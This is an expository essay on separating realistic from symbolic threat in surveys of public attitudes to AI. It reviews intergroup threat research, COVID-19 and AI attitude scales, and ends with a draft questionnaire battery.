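# Separating Realistic from Symbolic Threat in Public Attitudes to Advanced AI

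## Two kinds of threat, and two meanings of "realistic"

Surveys that ask people how worried they are about artificial intelligence (AI) find a good deal of concern. To explain this concern, psychologists have borrowed a distinction from research on prejudice between human groups. A *realistic threat* is a perceived threat to tangible goods such as life, health, income, safety or power. A *symbolic threat* is a perceived threat to a group's values, identity, meaning or way of life. A general question about concern covers both without separating them.

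Suppose two people answer "very concerned". One translates contracts for a living and expects to lose most of her income to machine translation. The other is a retired cabinetmaker with a secure pension. He has watched a program produce in minutes the kind of design he spent forty years learning to draw, and he feels that human skill is worth less than it was. Money for retraining might help the translator but would not help the cabinetmaker. A pollster counts them together, so the published percentage doesn't show a government how many people have each kind of concern. Concern also differs from a *risk belief*, a judgement of how likely a stated harm is and how bad it would be, because people can be very concerned about something they think unlikely.

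### Where the distinction comes from

Realistic group conflict theory, which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif set out in the 1960s, attributes hostility between groups to competition. As *Exploring the Motivation Behind Discrimination and Stigmatization Related to COVID-19* (Demirtaş-Madran, 2020) summarizes the theory, people dislike an *outgroup* (a group they see as other than their own) because they think its members compete with them for money, political power, status or welfare. Social identity theory, which dates from the 1970s, holds that the mere existence of two groups is enough to cause hostility, even without competition, because people protect their self-esteem by ranking their own group above others.

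The idea of symbolic threat owes much to a puzzle in American opinion surveys. White Americans increasingly endorsed racial equality in principle but opposed particular policies, above all busing, in which districts integrated schools by sending children outside their own neighbourhoods. Sears, Hensler and Speer (1979), in *Whites' Opposition to "Busing"*, tested self-interest against political and racial attitudes as explanations. If self-interest drove the opposition, it should have been strongest among people with something to lose, such as parents of children in public schools or residents of areas where busing was under way or rumoured. But such exposure predicted very little, and much less than political conservatism and a scale of racial intolerance did. Kinder and Sears (1981) reported a similar pattern in votes against a black mayoral candidate, where direct threats to white voters'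 jobs, neighbourhoods, schools and safety had little effect. They called the motive symbolic racism, a blend of hostility to black people with traditional values such as self-reliance and the work ethic.

Bobo (1983), in *Whites' Opposition to Busing*, reanalysed the same national surveys and reached a different conclusion. Sears and his colleagues had counted only threats to a person's own tangible well-being as self-interest. Bobo argued that people also defend their group's position, so they can have an interest at stake even if busing doesn't affect them personally. He found that the eight items on the intolerance scale fell into three clusters: support for segregation, opposition to government action on fair treatment, and a belief that the civil rights movement did harm. In the 1972 data, the belief that civil rights leaders were pushing too fast predicted opposition to busing, but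 support for segregation did not once the model included the other attitudes. Bobo interpreted that belief as a perceived threat to things white people possessed and valued.

His reading is plausible, but it isn't the only one possible. A respondent who complains that leaders push too fast may be protecting a position, or may simply dislike the people who are pushing. Bobo conceded that neither side had data that could fully test whether hostility learned in childhood was the underlying cause. Arguments about AI polls face the same difficulty, since people can agree with the same questionnaire statement for different reasons.

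Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan stopped choosing between the explanations and put them into one model. Stephan, Ybarra and colleagues (1998), in *Prejudice toward immigrants to Spain and Israel*, used four kinds of threat together to predict attitudes to immigrants, and Stephan and Stephan, in *An Integrated Threat Theory of Prejudice*, gave the theory its standard statement in 2000. The four components were:

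- realistic threats to the group's power, resources and well-being
- symbolic threats, which arise from differences in values
- intergroup anxiety, the unease people feel about dealing with members of the other group
- negative stereotypes, which lead people to expect bad behaviour from it

*Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes*, a review by Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006), pooled 95 samples and found that people who perceived more threat held more negative attitudes toward outgroups. Few of the studies were experiments, however, so the results could not show whether the perceived threat or the dislike came first.

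Later versions of the theory keep only realistic and symbolic threats, and divide each by whether the target is the group or an individual member. Demirtaş-Madran describes the four resulting types. Realistic group threats concern the group's existence, its economic and political power, or its members' physical and material well-being. Realistic individual threats concern one member's life, health, money or security. Symbolic group threats concern the group's worldview, and symbolic individual threats concern a person's honour, identity or self-esteem.

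*Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2022) measured all four types of threat from medical AI. The 330 participants considered a genetic screening report that came either entirely from an AI system or from a doctor who used the AI's results. The realistic individual threat was loss of privacy, and the symbolic individual threat was that the system would overlook the particulars of one's own case. The realistic group threat was job losses among health workers, and the symbolic group threat was measured by a single question on whether medical AI would threaten the country's health care system. People were less willing to accept the fully automated report (3.63 against 4.05 on a five-point scale). In the statistical model, privacy accounted for about 27 per cent of the difference, neglect of the patient's particulars for 12.5 per cent and jobs for 8 per cent.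 The effect of the symbolic group question could not be distinguished from zero.

So the four types of threat can be applied to AI, and patients thinking about their own care seem to worry most about what could happen to them personally. But the weak result for symbolic group threat deserves little weight, because a single item is a poor measure of such a broad concept, and a threat to a health care system sounds at least as much like a realistic threat as a symbolic one.

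### Status and human distinctiveness

Two narrower ideas often come up in discussions of AI. The first is *status threat*, a perceived loss of rank or esteem relative to others, with or without a material loss. A radiologist may perceive a status threat if colleagues stop consulting her about difficult scans and use software instead, even if her salary stays the same.

Researchers disagree about whether loss of status is a realistic or a symbolic threat. *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme*, a study of prejudice during the pandemic, lists social status with money and political power as finite resources that groups compete for, which would make its loss a realistic threat. Bobo also counted challenges to group status as realistic interests, but Demirtaş-Madran classes loss of reputation as a symbolic individual threat. Stephan, Stephan and colleagues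 (2016), in *Intergroup Threats*, define realistic threats by "tangible harm" but include embarrassment and feeling inept, which is a very loose use of "tangible". Riek, Mania and Gaertner avoid the problem by listing threats to group esteem as a separate type. Analysts who use an existing scale of realistic threat should therefore check it for status items and preferably score them separately.

*Group position and the genesis of threat*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, makes a more radical proposal, that the fear of losing a privileged position creates both realistic and symbolic threats. It builds on the sociologist Herbert Blumer's account of prejudice as a sense of group position, a shared feeling about where one's own group belongs in relation to others. Bobo developed that account in *Prejudice as Group Position*. If the proposal holds for AI, a lawyer's fear for the standing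 of the profession might lead them to report both that AI will eliminate jobs and that it will devalue human judgement. The paper is a theoretical synthesis with no data about AI, so this remains a possibility to test.

*Human distinctiveness threat* is the form of symbolic threat in which machines seem to erode what sets humans apart. It differs from status threat, which concerns a place in a ranking, because a machine can blur the boundary between humans and machines without lowering anyone's rank. For example, a person who has never written poetry, and so has no reputation as a poet to lose, can still mind that a program writes good poems. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a related "AI effect", in which people try to distinguish humans from advanced systems that share human attributes.

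Symbolic threat covers more than threats to human uniqueness. Some people object to AI on religious grounds and others because it might end a craft or a local custom, and neither objection has to involve feelings about human uniqueness. Danbold and Huo (2022) argue that, in research on human groups, the definition of symbolic threat is so broad that it covers several non-material threats, which different groups experience differently.

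### The trap in the word "realistic"

In everyday English, a realistic fear is one that the facts support, but in threat research "realistic" describes the kind of good at stake, whether or not the perception is accurate. A person can therefore perceive a realistic threat where there is nothing to fear. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* (Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili, 2018) quotes the theory's originators as saying that "perceived threats have real consequences", whether or not the perceptions are accurate. It cites a German study in which the actual proportion of immigrants did not predict hostile attitudes, but people's estimates of that proportion did. Actual conditions can matter too, and the paper also cites work in which a poor economy or a large minority population made attitudes worse.

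The busing dispute shows how easy it is to confuse the two senses. Sears, Hensler and Speer measured self-interest by people's actual exposure to busing, and concluded that opposition came from its "symbolism" and not from the "reality" of contact between children. They treated the symbolic as the opposite of the real. Bobo used "realistic" for threats that white people perceived, and noted in the same article that school districts had usually desegregated with few problems. Many of the parents he had in mind therefore perceived a "realistic" threat that was largely mistaken.

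Someone who first meets these terms in a report on AI is likely to make the same mistake, by reading "realistic threat" as praise for the respondent's judgement and "symbolic threat" as a polite term for an imaginary one. The kind of good under threat is separate from the quality of the evidence, so a threat of either kind can be well or poorly supported. The four people in the table are invented.

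| | Evidence supports the belief | Evidence does not support the belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Tangible good** (realistic threat) | A translator expects to earn less this year. Her two largest clients have already switched to machine translation. | A hospital porter expects the hospital's new AI system to take his job. The system only books appointments, and the hospital is hiring more porters. |
| **Symbolic good** (symbolic threat) | Members of a parish feel that their custom of writing their own prayers is dying. Since the parish began to use a chatbot, nobody has written one. | A poet feels that readers no longer care whether a person wrote a poem. Nearly all the readers of her magazine, when the editor asks them, say that they care a great deal. |

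The parishioners have good grounds for their symbolic concern, while the porter's belief in a realistic threat is wrong, at least for now. If the hospital buys a different machine next year, the same belief may become correct, so any judgement about whether a belief fits the evidence needs a date.

Evidence can only address the factual part of a concern. It can show that the prayers have stopped or that the translator's income will fall, but not whether the parishioners are right to mind or how much the loss should trouble the translator. Some symbolic concerns contain hardly any factual claim. A person who finds it degrading for a machine to judge a human being is not predicting anything, so an analyst should leave that answer out of the columns instead of marking it as unsupported.

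### Three questions about a concerned answer

Public attitudes to AI raise three separate questions: what respondents think is at stake, what motivates them to say so, and whether their beliefs fit the evidence. Disputes about public opinion on AI often start with one of these questions and end by answering another.

An accountant who agrees that AI will destroy jobs is naming a tangible stake, but her answer could have several motives. She may simply fear unemployment. She may also resent that clients have stopped asking her advice, and mention jobs because that seems more respectable than mentioning pride. Or she may dislike AI in general and agree with any unfavourable statement about it, in which case her answer reflects a *general AI attitude*, an overall liking or dislike that can influence answers to every question about AI. Her motives don't affect whether AI will destroy jobs in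 accountancy.

Makashvili and colleagues raise the same doubt about the questionnaires that threat research has relied on. One item for realistic threat asked white Americans whether black people have more economic power than they deserve. Agreement could equally reflect a perceived threat or an existing prejudice. To avoid this problem, the researchers gave 589 Georgian students newspaper articles about an invented people, the Abirians. One version reported that the Abirians would soon settle in Georgia and would compete for jobs, raise taxes and perhaps spread hepatitis C. Another reported the same plan but focused on their religion and customs. A third described them neutrally. One of the two measures of social distance asked about accepting an Abirian as a spouse, a boss or a child's teacher. The average score on this measure was 3.39 out of 5 after the article on jobs and disease, 3.47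 after the one on religion and customs, and 2.82 after the neutral one.

The neutral article did not mention any settlement in Georgia, so part of the gap between 2.82 and the other two figures may come from the news that strangers were coming. That problem does not affect the comparison between the two threatening articles. They described quite different stakes but produced about the same amount of hostility, with no statistically significant difference. If concern about AI behaves similarly, analysts will not be able to tell which kind of threat people perceive from how concerned they are, and will have to ask directly about the stakes.

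### Is AI an outgroup?

All of this theory was originally about groups of people. Seaborn (2025) traces how the spread of social robots and chatbots has led researchers to ask whether and how artificial agents take part in the group processes that social identity theory describes.

Some evidence suggests that people treat AI as an outgroup. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this, and mention the online popularity of "clankers", a slur for robots and AIs. People would be unlikely to use a slur for something they saw as a mere appliance, though some of them are surely joking. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, argue more precisely that not every nonhuman thing is an outgroup, because people compare their own group only with things that are similar and close to it. AI might qualify once it seems humanlike and close to human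 ability. Wang and Peng found that Chinese adults with more hands-on experience of AI identified more strongly with humankind, relative to their identification with their own nation. The relation held in a second sample of 981 people after the researchers controlled for perceived AI threats, education, international experience, age and gender.

We would expect this if an outgroup had appeared and drawn humans together, but it is only a correlation, and some other trait may lead people both to take up AI and to identify with humanity. It also doesn't measure hostility, since a person can feel more human around machines without being hostile to them.

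A first experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the outgroup account explains only a small part of people's reluctance to accept surgery by AI. They randomly assigned 446 people to read about surgery by a human specialist, a specialist with AI assistance or an autonomous AI system, and told everyone that the robots were as accurate as human specialists. Willingness to accept the operation fell from 4.47 out of 5 for a human surgeon to 3.40 for a fully autonomous system. Intergroup anxiety, measured by how nervous, worried and afraid people felt about the operation, accounted for about 17 per cent of that drop. Even that figure may be too high, because people can fear an operation by a robot for reasons unrelated to groups.

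The theory is also hard to apply to AI in other ways. Most members of human outgroups know which group they belong to, but there is no settled view of what counts as AI. The word covers spam filters, chatbots, surgical robots and systems that nobody has built yet, so two respondents may have quite different things in mind. Descriptions matter as well. Pauketat and colleagues found that emphasizing an AI's autonomy raised perceived threat more than emphasizing its capacity to feel.

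A further difficulty is that researchers who measure symbolic threat typically ask whether an outgroup's values differ from one's own, on the assumption that difference is threatening. Danbold and Huo showed that this is too simple even among humans. They studied the fear of dominant groups that they will cease to define the larger category, as White Americans have tended to define "American", and found such groups surprisingly tolerant of difference as long as they expected newcomers to assimilate. With AI, assimilation may itself be the threat, because a machine that comes to talk and joke like a person erodes human distinctiveness. A scale copied from immigration research, with "AI" in place of a nationality, could miss this fear completely.

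Ownership is probably the most serious problem. Realistic group conflict theory describes situations like that of an immigrant who competes for a job and also collects the wage. An AI system that does a translator's work earns nothing. The gain goes to the company that sells it, to the client who pays less, or to another translator who uses it to take on twice the work. The translator's outgroup may well be one of these, and her complaint about "AI" may really be about an employer. The cabinetmaker's complaint would stand even if nobody owned the program and it were free to use. Competition for tangible goods therefore fits AI companies and the people who gain from AI better than it fits the machines, whereas the threat to human distinctiveness fits the machines themselves. The two-part distinction can still apply, and researchers have even written realistic and symbolic threat questions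 about COVID-19, where the source of the threat was a virus. But a question that names only "AI" leaves each respondent to decide who or what poses the threat.

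## Sorting concerns about AI and writing the questions

To find out what people think is at stake, an analyst has to sort their concerns and then write a question for each. Sorting is easiest if the analyst rewrites every concern as a loss ("translators would lose income", "art would lose its meaning") and looks only at what would be lost. The threat is realistic if that is something tangible, and symbolic if it is a value, an identity or a meaning. How likely the loss is and how strongly people feel about it don't matter at this stage.

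Some concerns combine a tangible loss with a symbolic one, and two hypothetical questions can separate them. Would the person still object if they were fully compensated for the tangible loss? Would they still object if the tangible loss occurred but nothing else changed? A secure income might satisfy the translator, whereas the cabinetmaker already has one and is still unhappy. Someone who answers yes to both questions has a mixed concern, and the analyst should split the item in two instead of choosing one category. The analyst has to do this before the survey, because no later analysis can show which loss a respondent had in mind when answering a mixed item.

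| Concern | Item about a tangible loss | Item about a symbolic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | People in my line of work will earn less because of AI. | My work will mean less to me because of AI. |
| Loss of control | People will be unable to stop an AI system that is injuring someone. | It is degrading for a machine to make decisions about people's lives. |
| Extinction | AI will kill all or nearly all human beings. | Humanity will survive, but people will no longer live a truly human life. |
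| AI art | Artists will lose income to AI. | Art will mean less once machines can make it. |
| Religious objections | Believers will come to harm by following a chatbot's advice. | People who try to create minds are taking God's place. |
| AI companions | People who rely on AI companions will become ill from loneliness. | Friendship will mean less if people count programs as friends. |

### The hard cases

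Job loss can be both a realistic and a symbolic threat, because work gives many people a sense of purpose as well as a wage. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* separates three things that workers may feel when they expect AI to replace them: job insecurity, a threat to their professional identity, and a loss of meaning. It draws on identity threat theory, which holds that an identity can suffer in its value, its meanings or its enactment (the activities that express it). Suppose a court interpreter keeps her salary but now spends her days checking a machine's output. Judges may respect her less, she may no longer think of her work as helping people to be understood, and she has stopped interpreting. The paper classes job insecurity as a form of identity threat too, but under intergroup threat theory a worker who fears for her wage perceives a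 realistic threat.

Researchers often do not separate these losses. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* defines perceived AI threat as a belief that AI may harm one's opportunities, the value of one's abilities, one's career or one's social status. A student who expects to be poor could therefore get the same score as one who expects to lose status. Wang and Peng, whose study linked experience of AI to identification with humankind, measured threat by agreement with one statement, that AI "will replace almost all of our jobs". Because this statement is a forecast, someone who looks forward to a life without work can agree with it as strongly as someone who dreads one.

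Loss of control can mean injury or subordination. A runaway system that cuts off a city's electricity is a realistic threat because it endangers health and safety. Subordination can be a realistic or a symbolic threat. People who can no longer overrule a system have suffered a realistic loss even if nobody gets hurt, because power is a tangible good. But a patient may object on symbolic grounds if he finds it humiliating to wait for a program to allocate hospital beds, even though he knows that doctors can overrule it and thinks it allocates them well. The idea that autonomous machines threaten both kinds of good goes back at least to *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), a study of robots that distinguished threats to safety and resources from threats to human identity and uniqueness.

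Extinction is a realistic threat because the good at stake is life. The classification depends on the kind of good threatened, not the quality of the evidence, so it applies even if an analyst thinks extinction far-fetched. Extinction would also destroy a group's culture, but only because its members had died, so an item about death can stay on the realistic side. Vague wording causes more trouble, because some respondents will take "the end of humanity as we know it" to mean that everyone dies, and others will think of a world in which people have handed over everything interesting to machines.

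An illustrator may object to AI art because clients have stopped paying her, because a company used her pictures without payment, or because she thinks a picture should come from somebody's experience. The first two objections are about money and property, and the third is about meaning. *When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) argues that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, music or video) strengthens symbolic threat because it enters creative work, which people have long seen as uniquely human. This seems right for audiences, who lose no income when a program paints a picture. Working artists face both losses at once, and a survey that asked them only whether AI "threatens art" could not separate the two.

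Religious objections seem to be the clearest case of symbolic threat. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys in which people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI. The first related religiosity to anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second asked 411 religious Americans how much they saw AI as a threat, and tested three possible explanations: moral progressivism, a belief that God created humans in his image, and an aversion to "playing God". The paper suggests that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may help to explain the association between religiosity and negative attitudes.

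Religiosity is a poor stand-in for symbolic threat, though, because religious people can lose their jobs too, and knowing that someone is anxious about AI doesn't tell us what they are anxious about. Religious people are also not uniformly hostile to AI. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, points to the popularity of religious chatbots as a sign that resistance and openness coexist among believers. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI Recommendations*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes eight experiments by Keisha Cutright and Mustafa Karataş in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations of films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners. These results are compatible with the surveys, because the experiments changed what people had in mind for a few minutes,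 while the surveys compared more religious people with less religious ones. A believer can also let a program choose a film but object to one that hears confession, so the survey questions need to name the objection.

AI companions, the chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, raise concerns about health and money when users become isolated or pay for attention they can't do without. Another concern is that friendship with a program isn't friendship, and that people who accept it have forgotten something about being human. One candidate item tested in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* (Krägeloh, 2025) captures this second concern well. The item, adapted from a questionnaire about humanoid robots, expresses a fear that AI will make people forget how it feels to be human. It names no tangible harm, so a respondent who agrees is most likely reporting a human distinctiveness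 threat.

At least two people should sort the items without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree about an item, respondents will probably understand it in different ways too, so the item needs new wording.

### Naming the source of the threat

A survey item can describe a loss clearly without specifying who would cause it, so a translator who agrees that "AI threatens my income" may be blaming an employer. *The Four Artificial Intelligence Apprehension Scales* responds to a similar problem, that many measures treat AI as a single thing, by providing separate scales for personal AI, general AI, institutional AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. That division helps, but all four scales are about kinds of AI, so a grievance against an employer could still be recorded as apprehension about a technology.

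A survey can better identify whom respondents blame by keeping the loss constant and varying its source. It could ask a random third of respondents how much of a threat "AI systems" are to their income, another third about "companies that develop AI", and the rest about "employers that use AI". If the last version gets much higher scores, respondents are treating employers as the outgroup. The same experiment on an item about what it means to be human might well show little difference, or a higher score for "AI systems", since the threat to human distinctiveness does not depend on who owns them. This should be tested rather than assumed, because some people may feel insulted by the companies that set out to imitate them.

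### A template from the pandemic

A questionnaire about COVID-19 offers a good template for the questions, because it applied the theory to a threat that wasn't a human group. In *Measuring Realistic and Symbolic Threats of COVID-19 and Their Unique Impacts*, Kachanoff, Bigman and colleagues asked Americans how much of a threat, if any, the coronavirus outbreak was to each of ten things, on a scale from 1 (not a threat) to 4 (major threat). They adapted the five realistic items from a Pew Research Center poll, which had asked only about realistic threat, and wrote the five symbolic items themselves. Four of the symbolic items came from the theory's definition of symbolic threat, and the fifth concerned the freedom of the national group.

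The table gives each item's loadings in the first study. A loading shows how closely the answers to an item follow a factor, which is a pattern shared by a group of items. A loading near 1 means a close link, and one near 0 means almost none.

| Threat to... | Symbolic factor | Realistic factor |
|---|---|---|
| The rights and freedoms of the U.S. population as a whole | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| What it means to be American | 0.83 | −0.09 |
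| American values and traditions | 0.87 | −0.12 |
| American democracy | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| The maintenance of law and order in America | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Your personal health | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| The health of the U.S. population as a whole | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Your personal financial safety | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| The U.S. economy | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Day-to-day life in your local community | −0.03 | 0.63 |

Kachanoff and his colleagues ran three studies in the second half of March 2020 and recruited all participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Study 1 had 346 participants, of whom 193 had also answered a survey the previous October, before the pandemic. Study 2 had 537 participants. Study 3 surveyed 259 people from study 1 again about a week later. The paper reports a total of 1,195 participants, but some took part more than once, so the number of different people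 was closer to 900.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. In study 1, it was 0.77 for the realistic items and 0.85 for the symbolic items. The two scores correlated at 0.45, so people who perceived more of one threat tended to perceive more of the other, but many were high on only one. Study 2 gave similar figures (reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.86, and a correlation of 0.37), and a statistical model with two factors fitted the study 2 answers much better than a model with one.

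In study 2, the researchers estimated the effect of each kind of threat on social distancing while holding the other constant. Each extra point of realistic threat went with 0.41 points more self-reported distancing on a five-point scale, and each extra point of symbolic threat went with 0.14 points less. For support for distancing rules, measured on a seven-point scale, the figures were 1.21 points more and 0.66 points less. In study 3, threat scores from one week predicted answers the next week in the same directions. The researchers had expected this pattern because distancing protects people from the virus but also keeps them from the church services, sports events and family meals through which they express who they are.

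In study 2, support for distancing correlated at 0.35 with realistic threat and −0.20 with symbolic threat, but at only 0.03 with all ten items combined. A researcher using a single "COVID threat" scale would have concluded that perceived threat was unrelated to support for distancing.

The finding about what people did is weaker than the finding about what they supported, partly because the behaviour was self-reported. On its own, symbolic threat was almost unrelated to distancing (a correlation of −0.04 in study 2), and the negative link appeared only when the researchers controlled for realistic threat. In study 3, that link was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for political views, though the link between symbolic threat and support for the rules remained.

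The two threats also related differently to other outcomes. People who perceived more realistic threat reported washing their hands more, while symbolic threat had no reliable relation to handwashing, which doesn't disrupt anyone's way of life. Realistic threat was more strongly related to anxiety than symbolic threat was, even after the researchers controlled for people's anxiety in October. People who perceived more symbolic threat did more to express their national identity, such as cooking food that made them feel American.

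Between the interviews in studies 1 and 3, recorded deaths from COVID-19 in the United States rose from 100 to 1,243. The average realistic threat score among the people interviewed both times went from 3.20 to 3.18. Perhaps they had already expected the worst, and a scale that stops at 4 leaves little room for an increase. Still, a score like this doesn't measure how much danger there is.

Anyone who adapts the scale for AI should correct three weaknesses. One is that the realistic items cover both the respondent and the nation, while all the symbolic items concern the nation. The two factors may therefore partly reflect a division between everyday life and national politics. Kachanoff and his colleagues acknowledge that they left out individual symbolic threats such as dishonour.

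Some items also fell into groups where they don't obviously belong. Rights, democracy, and law and order have much to do with power and safety, which are tangible, but in the responses they grouped with values and traditions. "Day-to-day life in your local community" sounds like a way of life, but it grouped with health and money, perhaps because people thought of closed shops and empty shelves. An analyst's sorting is only a hypothesis about how respondents will answer.

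The stem also left the source of the threat unclear. It named the outbreak, but a virus can't do much to American traditions directly. The researchers' explanation is that distancing disrupted those traditions, so some respondents who rated the outbreak as a threat to American values were probably thinking of the lockdown. That would explain why they liked the lockdown less. A stem that named only "AI" would risk the same confusion between the technology and what governments and employers do with it.

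### What the existing AI scales ask

Several research groups have written scales to measure fear of AI or perceived threat from it, but few of these scales measure what people expect to lose. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) is organized around what an AI system does. After reading a short explanation of AI, respondents rated how threatening they found computer applications that recognize something, predict it, recommend an action or decide on one. Each function had three items, rated from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening), and the items contain blanks that researchers can fill in for any field. The study randomly assigned 891 members of a German online panel to versions about loans, hiring or medical treatment. The panel was not representative, and 82 per cent of the respondents had the highest school-leaving certificate.

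Respondents gave an AI that detects diseases an average threat rating of only 1.84, but they gave one that decides on medical treatment 4.02 and one that makes hiring decisions 4.44. The scale is therefore good for finding out which uses of AI people object to, but it doesn't show why. Someone who rates automated hiring as very threatening may expect the system to reject her unfairly and cost her a salary, or may think that nobody should have to be judged by a machine. A follow-up question about what would be lost would separate these reasons.

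Kieslich and colleagues also list the four items of an older scale that measures how afraid people are of robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, "artificial intelligence", and people who trust AI to do work. They criticize the scale for mixing robots with AI and broad fears with narrow ones. Only the item about workers specifies a loss, and it doesn't separate loss of income from loss of standing.

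The items that Zhou and colleagues used for medical AI follow intergroup threat theory more closely, but some of the wording doesn't fit its label. Their measure of symbolic individual threat included the statements that "my personal special condition will not be considered" and that no treatment plan could be based on it. A patient with a rare heart defect could agree because he resents being treated as a number, or because he thinks the wrong treatment will kill him, which is a realistic threat. Some of the reluctance that the study attributed to symbolic individual threat may therefore reflect realistic threat.

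The realistic group items have a different problem. They were about whether AI would take doctors' jobs, raise unemployment among health workers and make it harder for medical graduates to find work. The respondents were answering as patients, so most of them were judging threats to a group they didn't belong to. A patient might care about doctors as fellow human beings, or might hope that replacing them would make care cheaper.

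*Who Fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) presents a 37-item scale of fears about generative AI, including job displacement, social inequality and the loss of human autonomy. The researchers sensibly started with three focus groups, which can bring up fears that a theory misses, and then tested items on 303 people to arrive at the final 37. They also used a search algorithm to select a four-item short version, which they tried on 101 new participants. But they treat all the items as measures of a single fear, so the total score can't show whether someone is afraid of unemployment or of a less human world.

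An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Pose a Threat to Human Identity?* (Gabbiadini, Ognibene and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to the distinction. It asked about the chatbot as a realistic and symbolic threat to safety, jobs, resources, inequality, identity, uniqueness and value. Most of these are easy to sort, but "inequality" could refer to money or rank, and "value" to what a person earns or is worth.

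Other instruments ask about feelings without naming a loss. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs about AI, measured threat by asking whether people were scared that "something is going to happen to me" because of AI, or worried that something bad will happen to society. These items separate threats to the individual from threats to society, and the study asked separately about lack of control and powerlessness. But "something" could be a layoff, an accident or the decline of an art form. *The Age of Human Comparison With AI* (2026) describes a scale of anxiety about competence, based on the observation that people compare their own abilities with those of AI. The scale may suit an analyst interested in status.

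Krägeloh reviews the general attitude scales, which were not designed to separate types of threat. One has five items, three of them about fears, including job losses and the destruction of humankind, which are both realistic threats. Another has three parts, which cover concrete uses of AI, hypothetical uses, and emotions and relationships with AI. Krägeloh's own inventory, developed with 604 American adults, has eight items on positive attitudes and eight on negative ones. A general scale like these is useful alongside a threat battery to measure overall attitudes to AI, but it can't replace the battery.

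### "Threat", "worry" and "importance"

How a question describes people's reaction to a loss matters, as well as which loss it names. Surveys ask whether people feel threatened by something, are worried about it, or think it important, and reports often treat the answers as interchangeable. Bomm, Bergmann and Bakker (2025) compared the three in *Differentiating Threat Perception, Worry, and Issue Salience*. In late 2022, 1,863 Dutch adults rated twelve issues, including climate change, crime, inflation and the war in Ukraine, on separate seven-point scales for threat, worry and importance.

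Across the twelve issues, the correlation between feeling threatened by an issue and worrying about it averaged 0.70. The average was 0.58 between worry and importance, and 0.47 between threat and importance. The researchers concluded that threat and worry reflect the same underlying thing and that importance is separate.

Average ratings differed even where the correlations were high. On every issue, people rated importance highest, then worry, then threat. For the housing shortage, the averages were 5.79, 3.89 and 3.13. A homeowner, for example, can think the shortage very important without feeling threatened by it. The choice of word also affected how strongly answers correlated with political orientation. Being right-wing had a correlation of 0.41 with feeling threatened by the influx of asylum seekers, but only 0.26 with rating it as important.

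Some of these differences may come from other wording in the questions. The importance question was about problems facing the Netherlands, while the worry question was about consequences for the respondent personally. The survey also always asked about importance first, then worry, then threat, and the average ratings fell in that order, perhaps because respondents became less emphatic as they worked through 36 ratings. The broad conclusion probably still holds, but the exact gaps between the words are not reliable. The survey did not include AI among its issues.

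The safest course for a survey about AI is to use the same word throughout. If the questions about jobs ask how worried people are, and the questions about art ask how important it is to keep art human, the symbolic concerns could look larger only because of the wording. Similarly, the percentage who are "worried" in one poll isn't comparable to the percentage who see "a threat" in another. On the Dutch seven-point scales, worry scored 0.37 to 0.82 points higher than threat.

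The word "afraid" adds a further complication, because Kieslich and colleagues treat a perceived threat as a judgement that comes before fear and doesn't always lead to it. In their example, a person whose loan application goes to an AI system judges what a refusal would do to her, rather than fearing the computer itself. She becomes frightened only if the threat seems serious and she sees no way to cope with it. So a person with savings and one without could agree about the threat but answer a question about fear quite differently.

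If "threat" and "worry" mean nearly the same thing, part of any link between a threat battery and a question about concern comes from asking the same question twice. This makes it hard to use perceived threat to explain concern about AI. Asking about specific losses reduces this problem, because "How much of a threat is AI to your income?" overlaps less with "How concerned are you about AI?" than "How threatened do you feel by AI?" does.

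### A draft battery for AI

The ten items below adapt the COVID-19 scale to AI. They are an illustration, and nobody has validated them. The stem is "Over the next ten years, how much of a threat, if any, will the use of AI be to each of the following?" The answers run from 1 (not a threat) to 4 (major threat), with a separate "don't know" option.

| Item | Kind of threat | Who would bear the loss |
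|---|---|---|
| Your own income | Realistic | The respondent |
| Your own physical safety | Realistic | The respondent |
| The number of paid jobs for people | Realistic | People in general |
| People's ability to shut down dangerous machines | Realistic | People in general |
| The survival of the human race | Realistic | People in general |
| Your own sense of purpose | Symbolic | The respondent |
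| The beliefs you live by | Symbolic | The respondent |
| What it means to be human | Symbolic (human distinctiveness) | People in general |
| What art means to people | Symbolic | People in general |
| What friendship means to people | Symbolic | People in general |

Both halves now have two items about the respondent and three about people in general, so a difference between the halves can't simply reflect a difference between personal and collective losses. The group is humanity because human distinctiveness concerns how humans differ from machines. A study of one profession or church would name that group instead. The time limit is there because some respondents would otherwise think of the chatbot on their phone and others of machines that don't exist yet. "The use of AI" still doesn't specify who uses it, and a large survey could randomly vary that phrase as described above.

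Status is deliberately left out because researchers disagree about whether it is a realistic or a symbolic threat. An analyst who needs it can add "the respect other people have for your work" and report the answers separately.

The draft has weaknesses visible before testing. A father who sees providing for his children as his purpose in life may be thinking of his wage when he answers the item about purpose. "What it means to be human" may puzzle people who have never wondered about it. The realistic items also differ widely. An office clerk can be sure that AI will take her job and find talk of extinction absurd, so the average of her five answers would describe neither view. It would be wise to publish the answers to each item as well as the two averages.

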